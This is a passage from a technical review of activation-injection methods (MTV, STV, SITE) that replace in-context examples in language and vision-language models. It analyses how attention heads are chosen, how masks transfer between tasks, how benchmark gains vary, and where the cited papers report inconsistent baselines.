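Here $q_t$ is the bare question, $c_t$ is the same question preceded by examples, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between the two activations. Ma and colleagues keep the 64 heads with the largest averages. This step doesn't require correct answers to the questions or trial and error. The most sensitive heads were much the same with 100 samples as with 500, but differed between models and tasks.

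Ma and colleagues then use REINFORCE to decide what to inject, having sorted each head's recorded activations into 16 clusters. The search stores 16 probabilities for each of the 64 heads, one per cluster centre. It draws a centre for every head, runs the model, and makes the choices in high-scoring combinations more likely. There are 16^64, or 2^256, combinations. To reduce noise, they subtract a running mean from the reward and divide by a running standard deviation. At the end, they take the most probable centre for each head rather than drawing one. STV scored higher than MTV in all their tests.

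The ranking is flawed because it measures how far examples move an activation, not whether the movement helps. It also favours heads with large activations. A head whose activation typically has length 10 and changes by a fifth of that scores 2. A head whose activation has length 1 and doubles scores only 1, though the examples have arguably affected it more.

Hojel and colleagues tried a different ranking that also ignored the model's answers. They scored each place by how much its activation varied between tasks compared with within a task. Overwriting the top-scoring places worked worse than overwriting random ones. The overlap on the object task was 0.150, against 0.170 for random places, and the errors on the other three tasks were larger. They warn that such a score can favour activations that track incidental features, such as the colours in a picture.

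On VizWiz, Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.2% as Ma and colleagues overwrote more of the heads ranked highest by STV, and it dropped sharply when they went beyond 300 heads. So injecting into these heads can work. But 35.2% is the unmodified model's accuracy, so the rise doesn't show that these heads are better places for an injection than others.

### Learning a weight for every head

In SITE, Park and colleagues avoid both ranking and random masks by mixing each head's activation $z$ with the mean $\mu$, as described earlier. The mixture $z'$ changes smoothly with the weight $\alpha$, so ordinary calculus gives the effect of a small change in $\alpha$ on the loss $L$, which is low when the model finds the right answer probable:

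$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'} \cdot (\mu - z)$$

If moving the activation towards the mean would lower the loss, gradient descent increases $\alpha$. A single backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. REINFORCE gets only one reward per mask, so it estimates each head's contribution by comparing many masks.

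Park and colleagues start every weight at 0.5 and take 400 gradient steps, training on labelled questions without examples in the prompt. The model's own weights and the mean activations stay fixed. Every 50 steps they measure the loss on separate validation examples, and they keep the version with the lowest loss.

Most of the weights end near 0 or 1, although nothing in the loss explicitly rewards this. The optimiser may be part of the reason. Park and colleagues compute each weight as the sigmoid of an underlying number, the same function used in REINFORCE to turn $\theta$ into a probability, and update that number with Adam at a learning rate of 0.2. When successive gradients agree, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradients are. Twenty-five steps in one direction would take the number from 0 to 5 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.993. A head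 with a slight but consistent effect can therefore end up with an extreme weight, so a weight near 1 is not evidence that a head matters much.

The method of choosing heads seems to affect accuracy a great deal. Park and colleagues ran MTV on the same four sets of text tasks, averaging activations over the same number of ten-example prompts, and its mean accuracy was 46.1%. That is 11 points below SITE with its weights rounded to 0 or 1, although both replace activations outright. The methods may also differ in which answer tokens they affect, but the choice of heads is the most obvious difference.

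### What the masks reveal

About half the heads end up with weights above 0.5. As described earlier, overwriting that half greatly improved accuracy, while overwriting the other half made it worse than no injection at all. Park and colleagues found the same contrast on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 55.7% when the selected half was overwritten and fell to 13.7% when the other half was overwritten.

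It is less clear what the selected heads convey. On ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 46.9%. ANLI has three answers, so guessing would get about a third right. A score of zero suggests that the model was not answering in the expected form, and much of the gain may come from fixing that.

Half the heads is also far more than the 2% that Todd and colleagues select, but the two methods use different criteria. Todd and colleagues look for the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer, and they add the sum of those heads' means without removing any existing activations. Park and colleagues' procedure increases a head's weight whenever this lowers the loss, even slightly. A head could therefore enter the mask because its mean conveys the task, or because its own activation was interfering with the task. Without examples in the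 prompt, for instance, some heads may push the model to continue the text in an unwanted way, and replacing their activations with almost any fixed vector might prevent this.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a mask from one task works for another. They changed only the set of heads to overwrite and kept the questions and mean activations of the task being tested.

| Task under test | Its own mask | Mask from a similar task | Mask from an opposed or unrelated task |
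|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (musician to instrument) |
| English to German | 68.2% | 71.4% (English to French) | 23.6% (previous item) |
| Find the only adjective among five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective among three) | 3.3% (verb among three) |
| Find the only verb among five words | 98.1% | 98.6% (verb among three) | 1.0% (adjective among three) |
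| Find the alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |

Masks for translation are nearly interchangeable, which suggests that translating into French and into German depends on many of the same heads. Masks for opposed tasks fail badly when swapped, even if the prompts look almost alike, so prompt layout alone doesn't explain which masks transfer.

Picking one of the five words at random would find the adjective 20% of the time, but with the mask from the verb task the model found it only 3.3% of the time, even though the means came from prompts about adjectives. If the means carried all the information about the task, and the mask only determined where it went, a poor mask should weaken the effect, not take accuracy below chance. Perhaps the choice of heads itself steers the model towards verbs. Park and colleagues learned each mask from labelled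 examples, and a thousand weights can store a good deal about a task. If so, some of SITE's accuracy comes from training the mask and not from the averaged examples, which would also help to explain why averaging over 50 prompts instead of one gained only a percentage point. Alternatively, accuracy may have fallen below chance because the model answered with words that were not on the list.

MTV's masks also transfer between tasks. Huang and colleagues chose heads in VILA-1.5-8B using VizWiz, then computed new means for OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge. Accuracy on OK-VQA was 38.3%, compared with 32.8% without injection and 40.6% with heads chosen for OK-VQA itself, so the VizWiz mask kept about 70% of the gain. A mask from the flower task also worked on photographs of birds, with 89.9% accuracy compared with 89.7% for a mask chosen for the bird task. But the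 model already scored 88.4% on the birds without injection, so it is hard to tell a good mask from a mediocre one there.

Hojel and colleagues also searched for a single set of places to overwrite for all their tasks, while keeping separate mean activations for each task. The colouring error rose from 0.453 with a task-specific set to 0.502 with the shared one, still below the original model's 0.618 when given an example.

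If masks transfer reliably, users could choose heads with plentiful or non-sensitive data and keep scarce or sensitive examples for computing the mean activations. Ngong and colleagues propose this for private data, for example by choosing the heads for a medical task with public images from a different hospital. But in their experiments, the stand-in for public data came from each benchmark's validation set, so they did not test transfer from one dataset to another.

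### Why repeated searches choose different heads

Ma and colleagues report that a sampling-based search such as MTV's selects inconsistent heads across repeated runs, and that some of these heads have little or no effect on the model's predictions. They treat this as a sign that the search selects heads poorly. That may be true, but these results can have several causes, not all of which make the mask less useful.

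One cause is the random draw at the end. Suppose the search ends with a probability of either 0.05 or 0.95 for each of 1,024 heads. Two masks drawn from these probabilities will still differ on about 97 heads, since each head has a 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 chance of differing. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 would remove this variation. The private-data variant of MTV that uses no public data samples candidate masks and keeps those that occur most often, but with so many heads this works only if nearly all the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. Even if every head had a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, two draws would match only about once in a billion times.

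Noise in the gradient also affects which heads are chosen. Suppose that overwriting a certain head raises the reward by 0.01 on average, while the random choice of the other heads makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the head's probability is near 0.5, its expected gradient is 0.01/4, or 0.0025, but the typical error in an estimate from 32 masks is about 0.044. Over 100 updates, the expected gradients add up to 0.25 and the typical error grows to about 0.44, so the total would have the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. For a head with five times the effect, the total would almost always have the right sign. Repeated searches should therefore agree on the few most influential heads and disagree on many of the others.

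If a head has no effect, nothing pushes its probability up or down. The probability drifts from its random starting value, and the final draw may well include the head. This would explain the ineffective heads that Ma and colleagues noticed.

Even without noise, searches with different starting values can arrive at different, equally good masks when some heads are redundant. Suppose heads A and B convey the same information, so that overwriting either one is as good as overwriting both. At first both have positive gradients. But once A's probability of being selected is close to 1, adding B no longer improves the reward, and B's gradient vanishes. If B's probability rises first, A's gradient vanishes instead.

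For someone who only wants accurate answers, redundant and ineffective heads do little harm, but noise can make the search leave out useful heads or include damaging ones. Huang and colleagues found that MTV's accuracy on VizWiz had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points over five random seeds. If the seeds also changed the search for heads, different masks gave similar results.

The disagreement is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain the model. One successful mask shows that overwriting those heads together is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that each head is necessary or that the heads outside the mask play no part when the model learns from examples in its prompt. The patching experiment by Park and colleagues has the same limit because it compares two halves of the model, not individual heads.

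STV ranks heads more consistently, but that doesn't show that it measures the right thing. Causal mediation measures a clearly defined effect for each head, but only on scrambled prompts and with heads overwritten one at a time. A more informative test would run a search many times, keep the heads that nearly every run selects, and then restore their original activations one head at a time to see how much accuracy falls.

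## How large are the gains in vision-language models, and do more examples increase them?

Huang and colleagues evaluated MTV mainly on four tests. Two of these, VizWiz and OK-VQA, consist of questions about pictures, which the model must answer in at most ten tokens. Ten people have answered each question, and the model's answer is scored by how many of them gave the same one, so the exact wording matters. For example, when an OK-VQA question asked for the black vegetable on a pizza, eight people wrote "olives" and two wrote "olive" (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026, *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*).

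The other two tests are Flowers, the task described earlier, which covers 102 flower species, and CUB, the same task with 200 bird species. Each question offers two species, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Huang and colleagues prepared the vectors with 30% of the species and tested them on the rest. The vectors contain nothing about the species in the test, so any gain must come from something general, such as how to make the comparison or how to answer.

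### The gains from MTV

For the image questions, Huang and colleagues used 500 labelled examples, including the 100 for choosing the heads. They tested four open models, including MANTIS, which combines an image encoder with Llama 3 and was trained to work with several images at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Model | No examples | 4 in prompt | 8 in prompt | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
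| VizWiz | Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| VizWiz | Idefics2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| VizWiz | VILA-1.5 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| VizWiz | MANTIS | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| OK-VQA | Qwen-VL | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| OK-VQA | Idefics2 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| OK-VQA | VILA-1.5 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| OK-VQA | MANTIS | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

On VizWiz, MTV raises models' scores by 10 to 27 percentage points compared with giving them no examples. Compared with putting eight examples in the prompt, the gain ranges from 1.3 points for Qwen-VL to 23.5 for MANTIS. The MANTIS figure is a poor measure of injection's benefit, because putting examples in the prompt lowered that model's score.

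The gains on OK-VQA are much smaller. Idefics2 gains 0.6 points and MANTIS gains 1.1. The test has about 5,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of up to 0.7 points, and these two gains could be noise. Qwen-VL gains 3.4 points, but four examples in the prompt give it the same gain. Only VILA does clearly better with MTV than with either kind of prompt.

One plausible reason for the difference is that VizWiz has a convention for the model to learn, the response "unanswerable", and examples can show how readily to use it. OK-VQA mostly tests whether the model knows a fact, and examples about other facts help little. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained two vectors directly on labelled answers, rather than recording activations from examples, and added them to the vectors that enter the first layer. Even with this training, the chat version of Qwen-VL improved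 only from 57.5% to 62.4% on OK-VQA.

On the species tests, the baseline is the prompt with its two labelled photographs, and MTV adds the injection.

| Model | Flowers, baseline | Flowers, with MTV | CUB, baseline | CUB, with MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 55.0 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| Idefics2 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| MANTIS | 87.4 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

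Qwen-VL gains more than 23 points on each test, and no other model gains more than 6. But Qwen-VL starts close to chance, and probably not because it can't recognise what is in the photographs. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the chat version of the same model averaged about 83% on Flowers, CUB and a similar test of textures without any labelled photographs (a figure derived from the five-test average they report). And when Ngong and colleagues clipped the activations and added random noise to protect privacy, Qwen-VL scored 96.2% on Flowers, compared with 76.8% for plain MTV. Noise can't teach a model to recognise flowers, so Qwen-VL could evidently tell many of them apart already, and the injection seems to fix the way it answers.

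A low score without examples often has such a cause. Ding and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Interleave-7B on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary image questions. Without examples it scored 27.7%, and for 99.1% of the questions they analysed, its most probable first token was a chat-format marker rather than part of an answer. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of question from the same hidden states with 99.2% accuracy. Eight examples raised the score to 68.6%. Large gains over a baseline like this are useful in practice but weak evidence that the model has learned a task.

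### The gains from STV

Ma and colleagues compared STV with MTV on the same four tests and on DTD, the texture test. STV ranks heads by how much examples change them and injects a cluster centre instead of the mean.

| Model and method | VizWiz | OK-VQA | DTD | Flowers | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, no injection | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-VL, MTV | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
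| Qwen-VL, STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 |
| Idefics2, no injection | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| Idefics2, MTV | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
| Idefics2, STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 76.8 |

The averages here are calculated from the individual scores because three of the averages that Ma and colleagues print are wrong. They print 68.9 for MTV and 72.1 for STV on Qwen-VL, and 76.0 for STV on Idefics2. These errors understate the lead of their own method, STV, over MTV. The correct lead is 4.8 points on Qwen-VL and 3.2 on Idefics2, while the printed averages give 3.2 and 2.4.

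About half of that lead comes from VizWiz, where STV is ahead by 12.7 and 8.1 points. On the other tests, its advantage ranges from 0.4 to 4.0 points. Ma and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret.

Ma and colleagues also seem to have copied most of MTV's scores instead of running MTV again. Seven of the eight MTV scores that appear in both papers are identical to the last digit. The exception is Qwen-VL on OK-VQA, where Ma and colleagues give MTV 60.5% but Huang and colleagues originally reported 62.0%, slightly above STV's 61.9%.

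Ding and colleagues reran MTV and STV three times each on Idefics2 and the chat version of Qwen-VL. Both scored lower on average than the two trained vectors. STV injected as many numbers as the trained vectors did, since 64 heads with 128 entries each hold 8,192 numbers, the same as two vectors of 4,096. Ding and colleagues conclude that fitting the injected values to the answers matters more than choosing where to put them. However, training the values requires gradients through the whole model, which MTV and STV avoid.

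### Different baselines in different papers

The baseline scores also vary between papers. The table shows what four papers report for Qwen-VL. Ding and colleagues used the chat version.

| Paper | VizWiz, no examples | VizWiz, MTV | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, 4 in prompt | OK-VQA, MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 35.2 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 35.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
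| Ngong and colleagues | 35.4 | 54.6 | – | – | 2.0 above no examples |
| Ding and colleagues | 45.5 | – | 57.5 | – | – |

The largest disagreement on OK-VQA is about plain prompting. Huang and colleagues report that four examples in the prompt raise Qwen-VL's accuracy by 3.4 points, while Ma and colleagues report a drop of 3.1 points. Ma and colleagues also report that STV beats the four-example prompt by 7.3 points, but STV's accuracy is level with Huang and colleagues' figure for the same prompt.

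Results for Idefics2 differ even more between papers, although both tested the base version. Huang and colleagues found that eight examples made almost no difference on OK-VQA, with accuracy at 52.4% before and 52.3% after. In Ding and colleagues' tests, examples raised accuracy from 29.5% to 57.4%. Ding and colleagues took their prompts and decoding settings from another line of work, which was apparently enough to make the examples very useful. MTV's 53.0% is 0.6 points above Huang and colleagues' better result, but 4.4 points below what Ding and colleagues got with a short prompt.

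Baselines for older task vectors have the same problem. On OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, function vectors score 59.0% in Huang and colleagues' paper and 52.8% in Ma and colleagues' paper. Even the higher score may not be the best function vectors can reach, because Huang and colleagues fixed the injection layer at 20, the value recommended for similar language models, and did not search for a better one.

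The most useful independent test of plain MTV comes from Ngong and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for their private version. They divided 900 examples into 100 groups, each with eight worked examples and a ninth whose question the model had to answer, and repeated everything with three random seeds. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL reached 54.6% and Idefics2 56.5%, both higher than Huang and colleagues reported in the original paper. Part of the improvement for Qwen-VL is due to the longer prompts. Huang and colleagues got 50.4% when they used eight examples per prompt, which is still about four points lower despite nearly the same settings.

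On TextVQA, which requires reading text in a picture, Ngong and colleagues found that MTV lowered Qwen-VL's score by 4.5 points compared with using no examples. Huang and colleagues had reported that MTV raised scores from 42.4% to 51.0% on TextVQA and from 19.1% to 34.9% on ChartQA, which asks about charts. They do not say which model they used, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The effect may depend on the model, since VILA gained 4.3 points on TextVQA in Ngong and colleagues' tests. VILA also gained 12.3 points on OK-VQA, compared with 7.8 in the original paper.

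MTV seems to help considerably on VizWiz, where two groups found gains of 10 points or more. On other benchmarks, it can do anything from lowering scores to raising them substantially. A difference of a few points between scores from separate papers means very little.

### Newer models

All the MTV and STV results so far come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Ding and colleagues tested three somewhat newer models, but only with trained methods, not with MTV or STV. Their results do show whether a fixed injection still helps these models.

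| Model | VizWiz, none | VizWiz, 4 in prompt | VizWiz, trained vectors | OK-VQA, none | OK-VQA, 4 in prompt | OK-VQA, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.7 | 56.5 | 68.4 | 19.4 | 47.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.1 | 54.5 | 71.3 | 54.5 | 43.0 | 64.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | 29.9 | 37.6 | 68.7 | 45.2 | 45.9 | 58.7 |

The trained vectors beat four examples in the prompt by more than 10 points in every case, so this kind of adaptation still helps newer models. We don't know whether averaged activations could do the same. They might well do worse, since both MTV and STV trailed the trained vectors on the older models. Four examples more than double InternVL3.5's score of 19.4% on OK-VQA, so the low score looks like another case of answers in the wrong form.

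Examples in the prompt can still help newer and larger models, though not on every task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compares Qwen3-VL with no examples and with 16. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the examples raised the counting score by 32.6 points on counterfactual images, which contradict what the model learned in training, but lowered it by 7 points on real images. If injected activations do roughly what examples do, a test on ordinary photographs could miss most of the benefit of injection for such models.

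### More prompts or longer prompts

MTV's main appeal is that it can use more examples than fit in a prompt, so its accuracy should rise as examples are added. Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen-VL on VizWiz. When they used 100 prompts, accuracy was highest with 16 examples per prompt, among the values they first tried. When they instead fixed the number of examples per prompt at four, accuracy was highest with 1,000 examples in total. They later tested larger combinations, up to 25 examples per prompt, the most their GPU could hold.

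| Examples per prompt | 100 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| 25 | 56.4 | 51.4 |

The first two rows are averages over five random seeds, and the last two appear to be single runs.

Accuracy rises by 11 points down the first column, as the prompts get longer. Across the table, doubling the number of prompts adds 3.1 points, then 1.4, then 0.2, and finally lowers accuracy by 5.0. The total number of examples predicts accuracy poorly. Eight hundred examples give 48.3% when split into 200 prompts of four and 50.4% when split into 100 prompts of eight, and 2,500 examples in 100 prompts give higher accuracy than 4,000 in 200.

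This is roughly what the arithmetic of averaging would lead one to expect. Suppose that an entry of a head's activation varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean over $T$ independent prompts then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

which is $0.10\sigma$ for 100 prompts and $0.07\sigma$ for 200. The first hundred prompts remove 90% of the random error, and the next hundred remove only another 3%. Longer prompts are different, because they change the activation that the mean is estimating. Qwen-VL answers VizWiz questions better with 25 examples in its prompt than with four, so the activations come from a model that is doing the task better.

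The same arithmetic makes the fall from 56.4% to 51.4% puzzling. A mean over 200 prompts estimates the same quantity as a mean over 100, only more precisely, so accuracy should not drop by five points. Saturation, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the fall, would produce a plateau instead. A more likely cause is the random search for heads, which they had to rerun for each new set of means, or an unlucky draw of examples. Ma and colleagues also saw STV's accuracy rise with more and longer prompts and then drop, which they attribute to noise from redundant examples. That explanation is also doubtful, at least for the number of prompts, because redundant examples should barely change an average.

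On Flowers, Huang and colleagues tested up to 500 comparisons, with one per prompt. Accuracy improved between 20 and 100 comparisons but not beyond that. They suggest that simpler tasks need fewer examples. There is also less to convey on Flowers, because the prompt already contains the labelled photographs and the answer is a single letter.

Ngong and colleagues found that changing the number of examples had almost no effect on accuracy in their private version of MTV. With 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 groups of VizWiz examples, accuracy was 49.8%, 49.1%, 50.6% and 48.7%. More groups should also have helped by reducing the noise added to protect privacy. Using 2, 8 or 16 examples per group made little difference either. But the results for 50 and 100 groups varied by 9 or 10 points between seeds, so this experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Huang and colleagues'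 table.

For text models, Park and colleagues varied the length of the prompts used to compute SITE's mean activations from 0 to 100 examples on four tasks. They single out finding the alphabetically last of five words as a task where longer prompts helped. A few examples may leave that rule ambiguous, though they are enough to show that a task is, for example, sorting news stories by topic.

### The choice and order of examples

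The choice of examples to average may matter more than their number. When Huang and colleagues replaced the random examples for Qwen-VL with ones chosen by the Facility Location algorithm, accuracy on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.1%. That is higher than any result in the table above, including those that used thousands of random examples.

Facility Location looks for a small set of examples that represents the whole collection. It picks the set $S$ that maximises

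$$\sum_i \max_{j \in S} s(i, j)$$

where $i$ runs over all the available examples and $s(i,j)$ is the similarity of examples $i$ and $j$. Each example in the collection thus counts as well represented if at least one chosen example resembles it. Suppose that 90% of the questions ask what an object is and 10% ask about its colour. Four random examples will include no colour question 66% of the time, but Facility Location would almost certainly include one, because a fourth object question adds little to the sum.

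Huang and colleagues measured similarity with a model that embeds text, so they presumably ignored the photographs when choosing examples. They do not explain why choosing examples this way helped so much. Each prompt may have contained a wider range of questions and answers, which made the task clearer, or rare kinds of question may have got more weight in the mean than they would in a random sample. The improvement can't come from estimating the ordinary mean more precisely, since 400 random examples already do that quite well.

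The same algorithm raised STV's accuracy on VizWiz by only 3.6 points, from 58.3% to 61.9%. STV may already get some of the same benefit by leaving out unhelpful activations when it chooses among 16 cluster centres for each head, whereas MTV has to use the mean of whatever examples it receives. These are single comparisons, and the 12.5-point gain should be reproduced on other models and tests before anyone relies on it.

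Bad examples did less damage. Huang and colleagues tested them on VizWiz and OK-VQA, two sets of image questions, by replacing one of the four examples in each prompt with one from the other set. MTV lost 2.2 points on VizWiz and 0.1 on OK-VQA, while ordinary four-example prompts lost 1.0 and 0.5. MTV is therefore not consistently more robust than plain prompting, even though it averages over 100 prompts. Averaging can't remove this kind of error because every prompt contains a misplaced example, which shifts the mean systematically. The test was also mild, since the replacements were still image questions with short answers, not examples with wrong answers or from an unrelated task. In Ma and colleagues' version of the test, STV lost 0.7 points on VizWiz.

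The order of examples made little difference to accuracy. Over five random orders, MTV's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with four examples per prompt and 0.9 with eight, compared with 0.8 and 1.5 for plain prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant. Averaging over 100 prompts should cancel most of the effect of order on the mean activations, so much of MTV's remaining variation probably comes from elsewhere, perhaps the search for attention heads.

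These standard deviations may also understate how much MTV varies in practice. Huang and colleagues describe the seeds as changing the order of the examples, not which examples were used. If the examples stayed the same, the small spread doesn't measure how much results depend on the choice of examples, and the success of Facility Location suggests that this choice matters.

### One prompt or a hundred

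Huang and colleagues also tried MTV without any averaging. They recorded VILA's activations from a single prompt with four examples and injected those.

| VILA-1.5 | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.0 | 32.8 |
| 4 examples in the prompt | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| Activations from one 4-example prompt | 57.4 | 40.0 |
| Mean activations from 100 such prompts | 55.2 | 40.6 |

On VizWiz, MTV scored higher with one four-example prompt than with a hundred prompts. Huang and colleagues say the single prompt also did better on OK-VQA, but by their figures it scored 0.6 points lower. Four examples were therefore enough to get nearly all of MTV's gain for this model.

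Huang and colleagues compare this result with ordinary four-example prompting, though they acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. Injection also needs labelled examples to choose the attention heads, and the main experiments used 100. The 18-point difference on VizWiz between injecting the activations and leaving the examples in the prompt may come largely from those extra examples, which plain prompting could not use.

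SITE shows the same pattern on text, with more repetitions. Averaging over 50 prompts instead of using one raised its overall accuracy by only a percentage point. Park and colleagues' results for each benchmark, with standard deviations over three seeds, show the effect of averaging more clearly.

| Text benchmark | No examples | One prompt | Mean of 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 short text tasks | 9.9 | 89.7 ± 0.60 | 90.0 ± 0.19 |
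| ANLI | 0.0 | 46.4 ± 0.51 | 47.3 ± 0.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.0 | 37.2 ± 0.84 | 38.8 ± 0.41 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 16.4 | 56.8 ± 1.42 | 58.0 ± 0.72 |

Averaging raises accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.5 points but cuts the variation between seeds by roughly half or more on each benchmark.

A single prompt can do this well because the heads are chosen after the activations are recorded. One prompt gives a noisy activation for each head, and some of these will be misleading. But the search, or the gradient descent in SITE, tests the activations on labelled questions and can leave out the heads where they hurt performance. It can also keep activations that happen to work better than the mean would. Selection therefore does part of what averaging would do, so averaging adds little once the heads are selected.

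In STV, accuracy also improved when labelled answers determined more of what the model received. Qwen-VL reached 49.2% on VizWiz with mean activations in the most sensitive heads, and using labelled questions to choose cluster centres added 9.1 points.

The content of the activations evidently matters. With the same procedure for choosing heads, Qwen-VL's accuracy rose by 11 points when the examples used to compute them came in longer prompts, and by 12.5 when Huang and colleagues chose better examples. But there is little support for the idea that MTV needs hundreds of examples in its average because it gradually learns from them, as a model might from a long prompt.

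Two controls would help show how much the choice of heads contributes by itself. One would repeat the single-prompt test on Qwen-VL with many different prompts, since the one used with VILA may have worked well by chance. The other would choose heads for activations that contain no information about the task, such as those from unrelated prompts. If accuracy on VizWiz still rose substantially, much of MTV's gain would have to come from switching off heads that interfere with answering.

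The results are encouraging for someone with few labelled examples, because one good prompt may supply activations nearly as useful as an average over hundreds of examples. The remaining labelled examples can then be used to choose the attention heads. Park and colleagues observed, outside their main experiments, that 30 to 50 labelled examples were generally enough for SITE to work well.

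## Is injection more accurate than a long prompt?

Whether injection is more accurate depends partly on how good the long prompt is. In several studies from 2026, the effect of adding more examples to the prompt on accuracy differed widely between tasks and models.

### How accuracy changes with prompt length

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Banking77, where the model has to match customers' messages to a bank with one of 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. Accuracy rose steadily until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per intent, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in total, and then levelled off. A prompt with 5,390 examples fills the model's 128,000-token context, so they could not test longer prompts. Going from 3,850 examples to 5,390 raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.3%. Shuffling the examples changed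 accuracy by 2 to 3 points, more than the 1.5 points gained from the last 1,540 examples.

They also tried up to 32 examples with the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on other tasks. The scores below are accuracy in per cent, except for DROP, which uses F1 (overlap with the right answer), and translation, which uses BLEU (overlap with a reference translation).

| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
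| DROP (questions about a passage) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| FDA (extracting information from documents) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level multiple choice) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| WMT16 (English to German) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

On every task except DROP, four examples gave most or all of the improvement. The jump on ARC-Challenge is too large for four examples to have taught the model science, so the examples probably showed it how to answer. Translation improved by only 3 points, which Upasani and colleagues say is because the model had already learned the task in training.

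Examples should help more with languages that are rare in the training data. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains on such languages level off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, in models that accept a million tokens. Accuracy then falls as the prompt approaches that limit.

Other experiments show that the best number of examples varies by task and model. In *AdapShot*'s tests on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% with 256 examples, 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, its score rose from 48.8% to 54.2% to 55.0% as the number of examples increased.

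Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found similar variation with only 0 to 15 examples. They tested five small models on judging whether one statement follows from another, using three tests. Llama 3.1 did best with a single example on all three, while Gemma 2 did best with 10 or 15. Phi-4-Mini failed badly on one test with up to five examples but reached 81% with 15.

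Examples that include worked reasoning fill the context much faster. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that one worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, so its experiments stop at 128 examples. When Upasani and colleagues put reasoning traces for hard science questions in the prompt, accuracy peaked at four traces.

A comparison with a prompt of one arbitrary length can therefore make injection look better than it is. A fair comparison would use the prompt length that works best for the model and task. Few experiments on injection have included a search for that length.

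### MTV against longer prompts

MTV's main results compare it with prompts of four and eight examples. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues also report longer prompts for Qwen-VL on VizWiz, the questions from blind people. Accuracy is 46.9% with 16 examples in the prompt and 49.8% with 25. Both figures are higher than MTV's headline result of 45.6%, which uses its standard settings and 500 labelled examples.

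MTV does better when its averages also come from longer prompts. The table compares leaving the examples in the prompt with averaging the activations from 100 prompts of the same length. The first two rows are averages over five random seeds, and the others appear to be single runs.

| Examples per prompt | Left in the prompt | MTV, 100 such prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 3.9 |
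| 8 | 42.9 | 50.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 6.6 |

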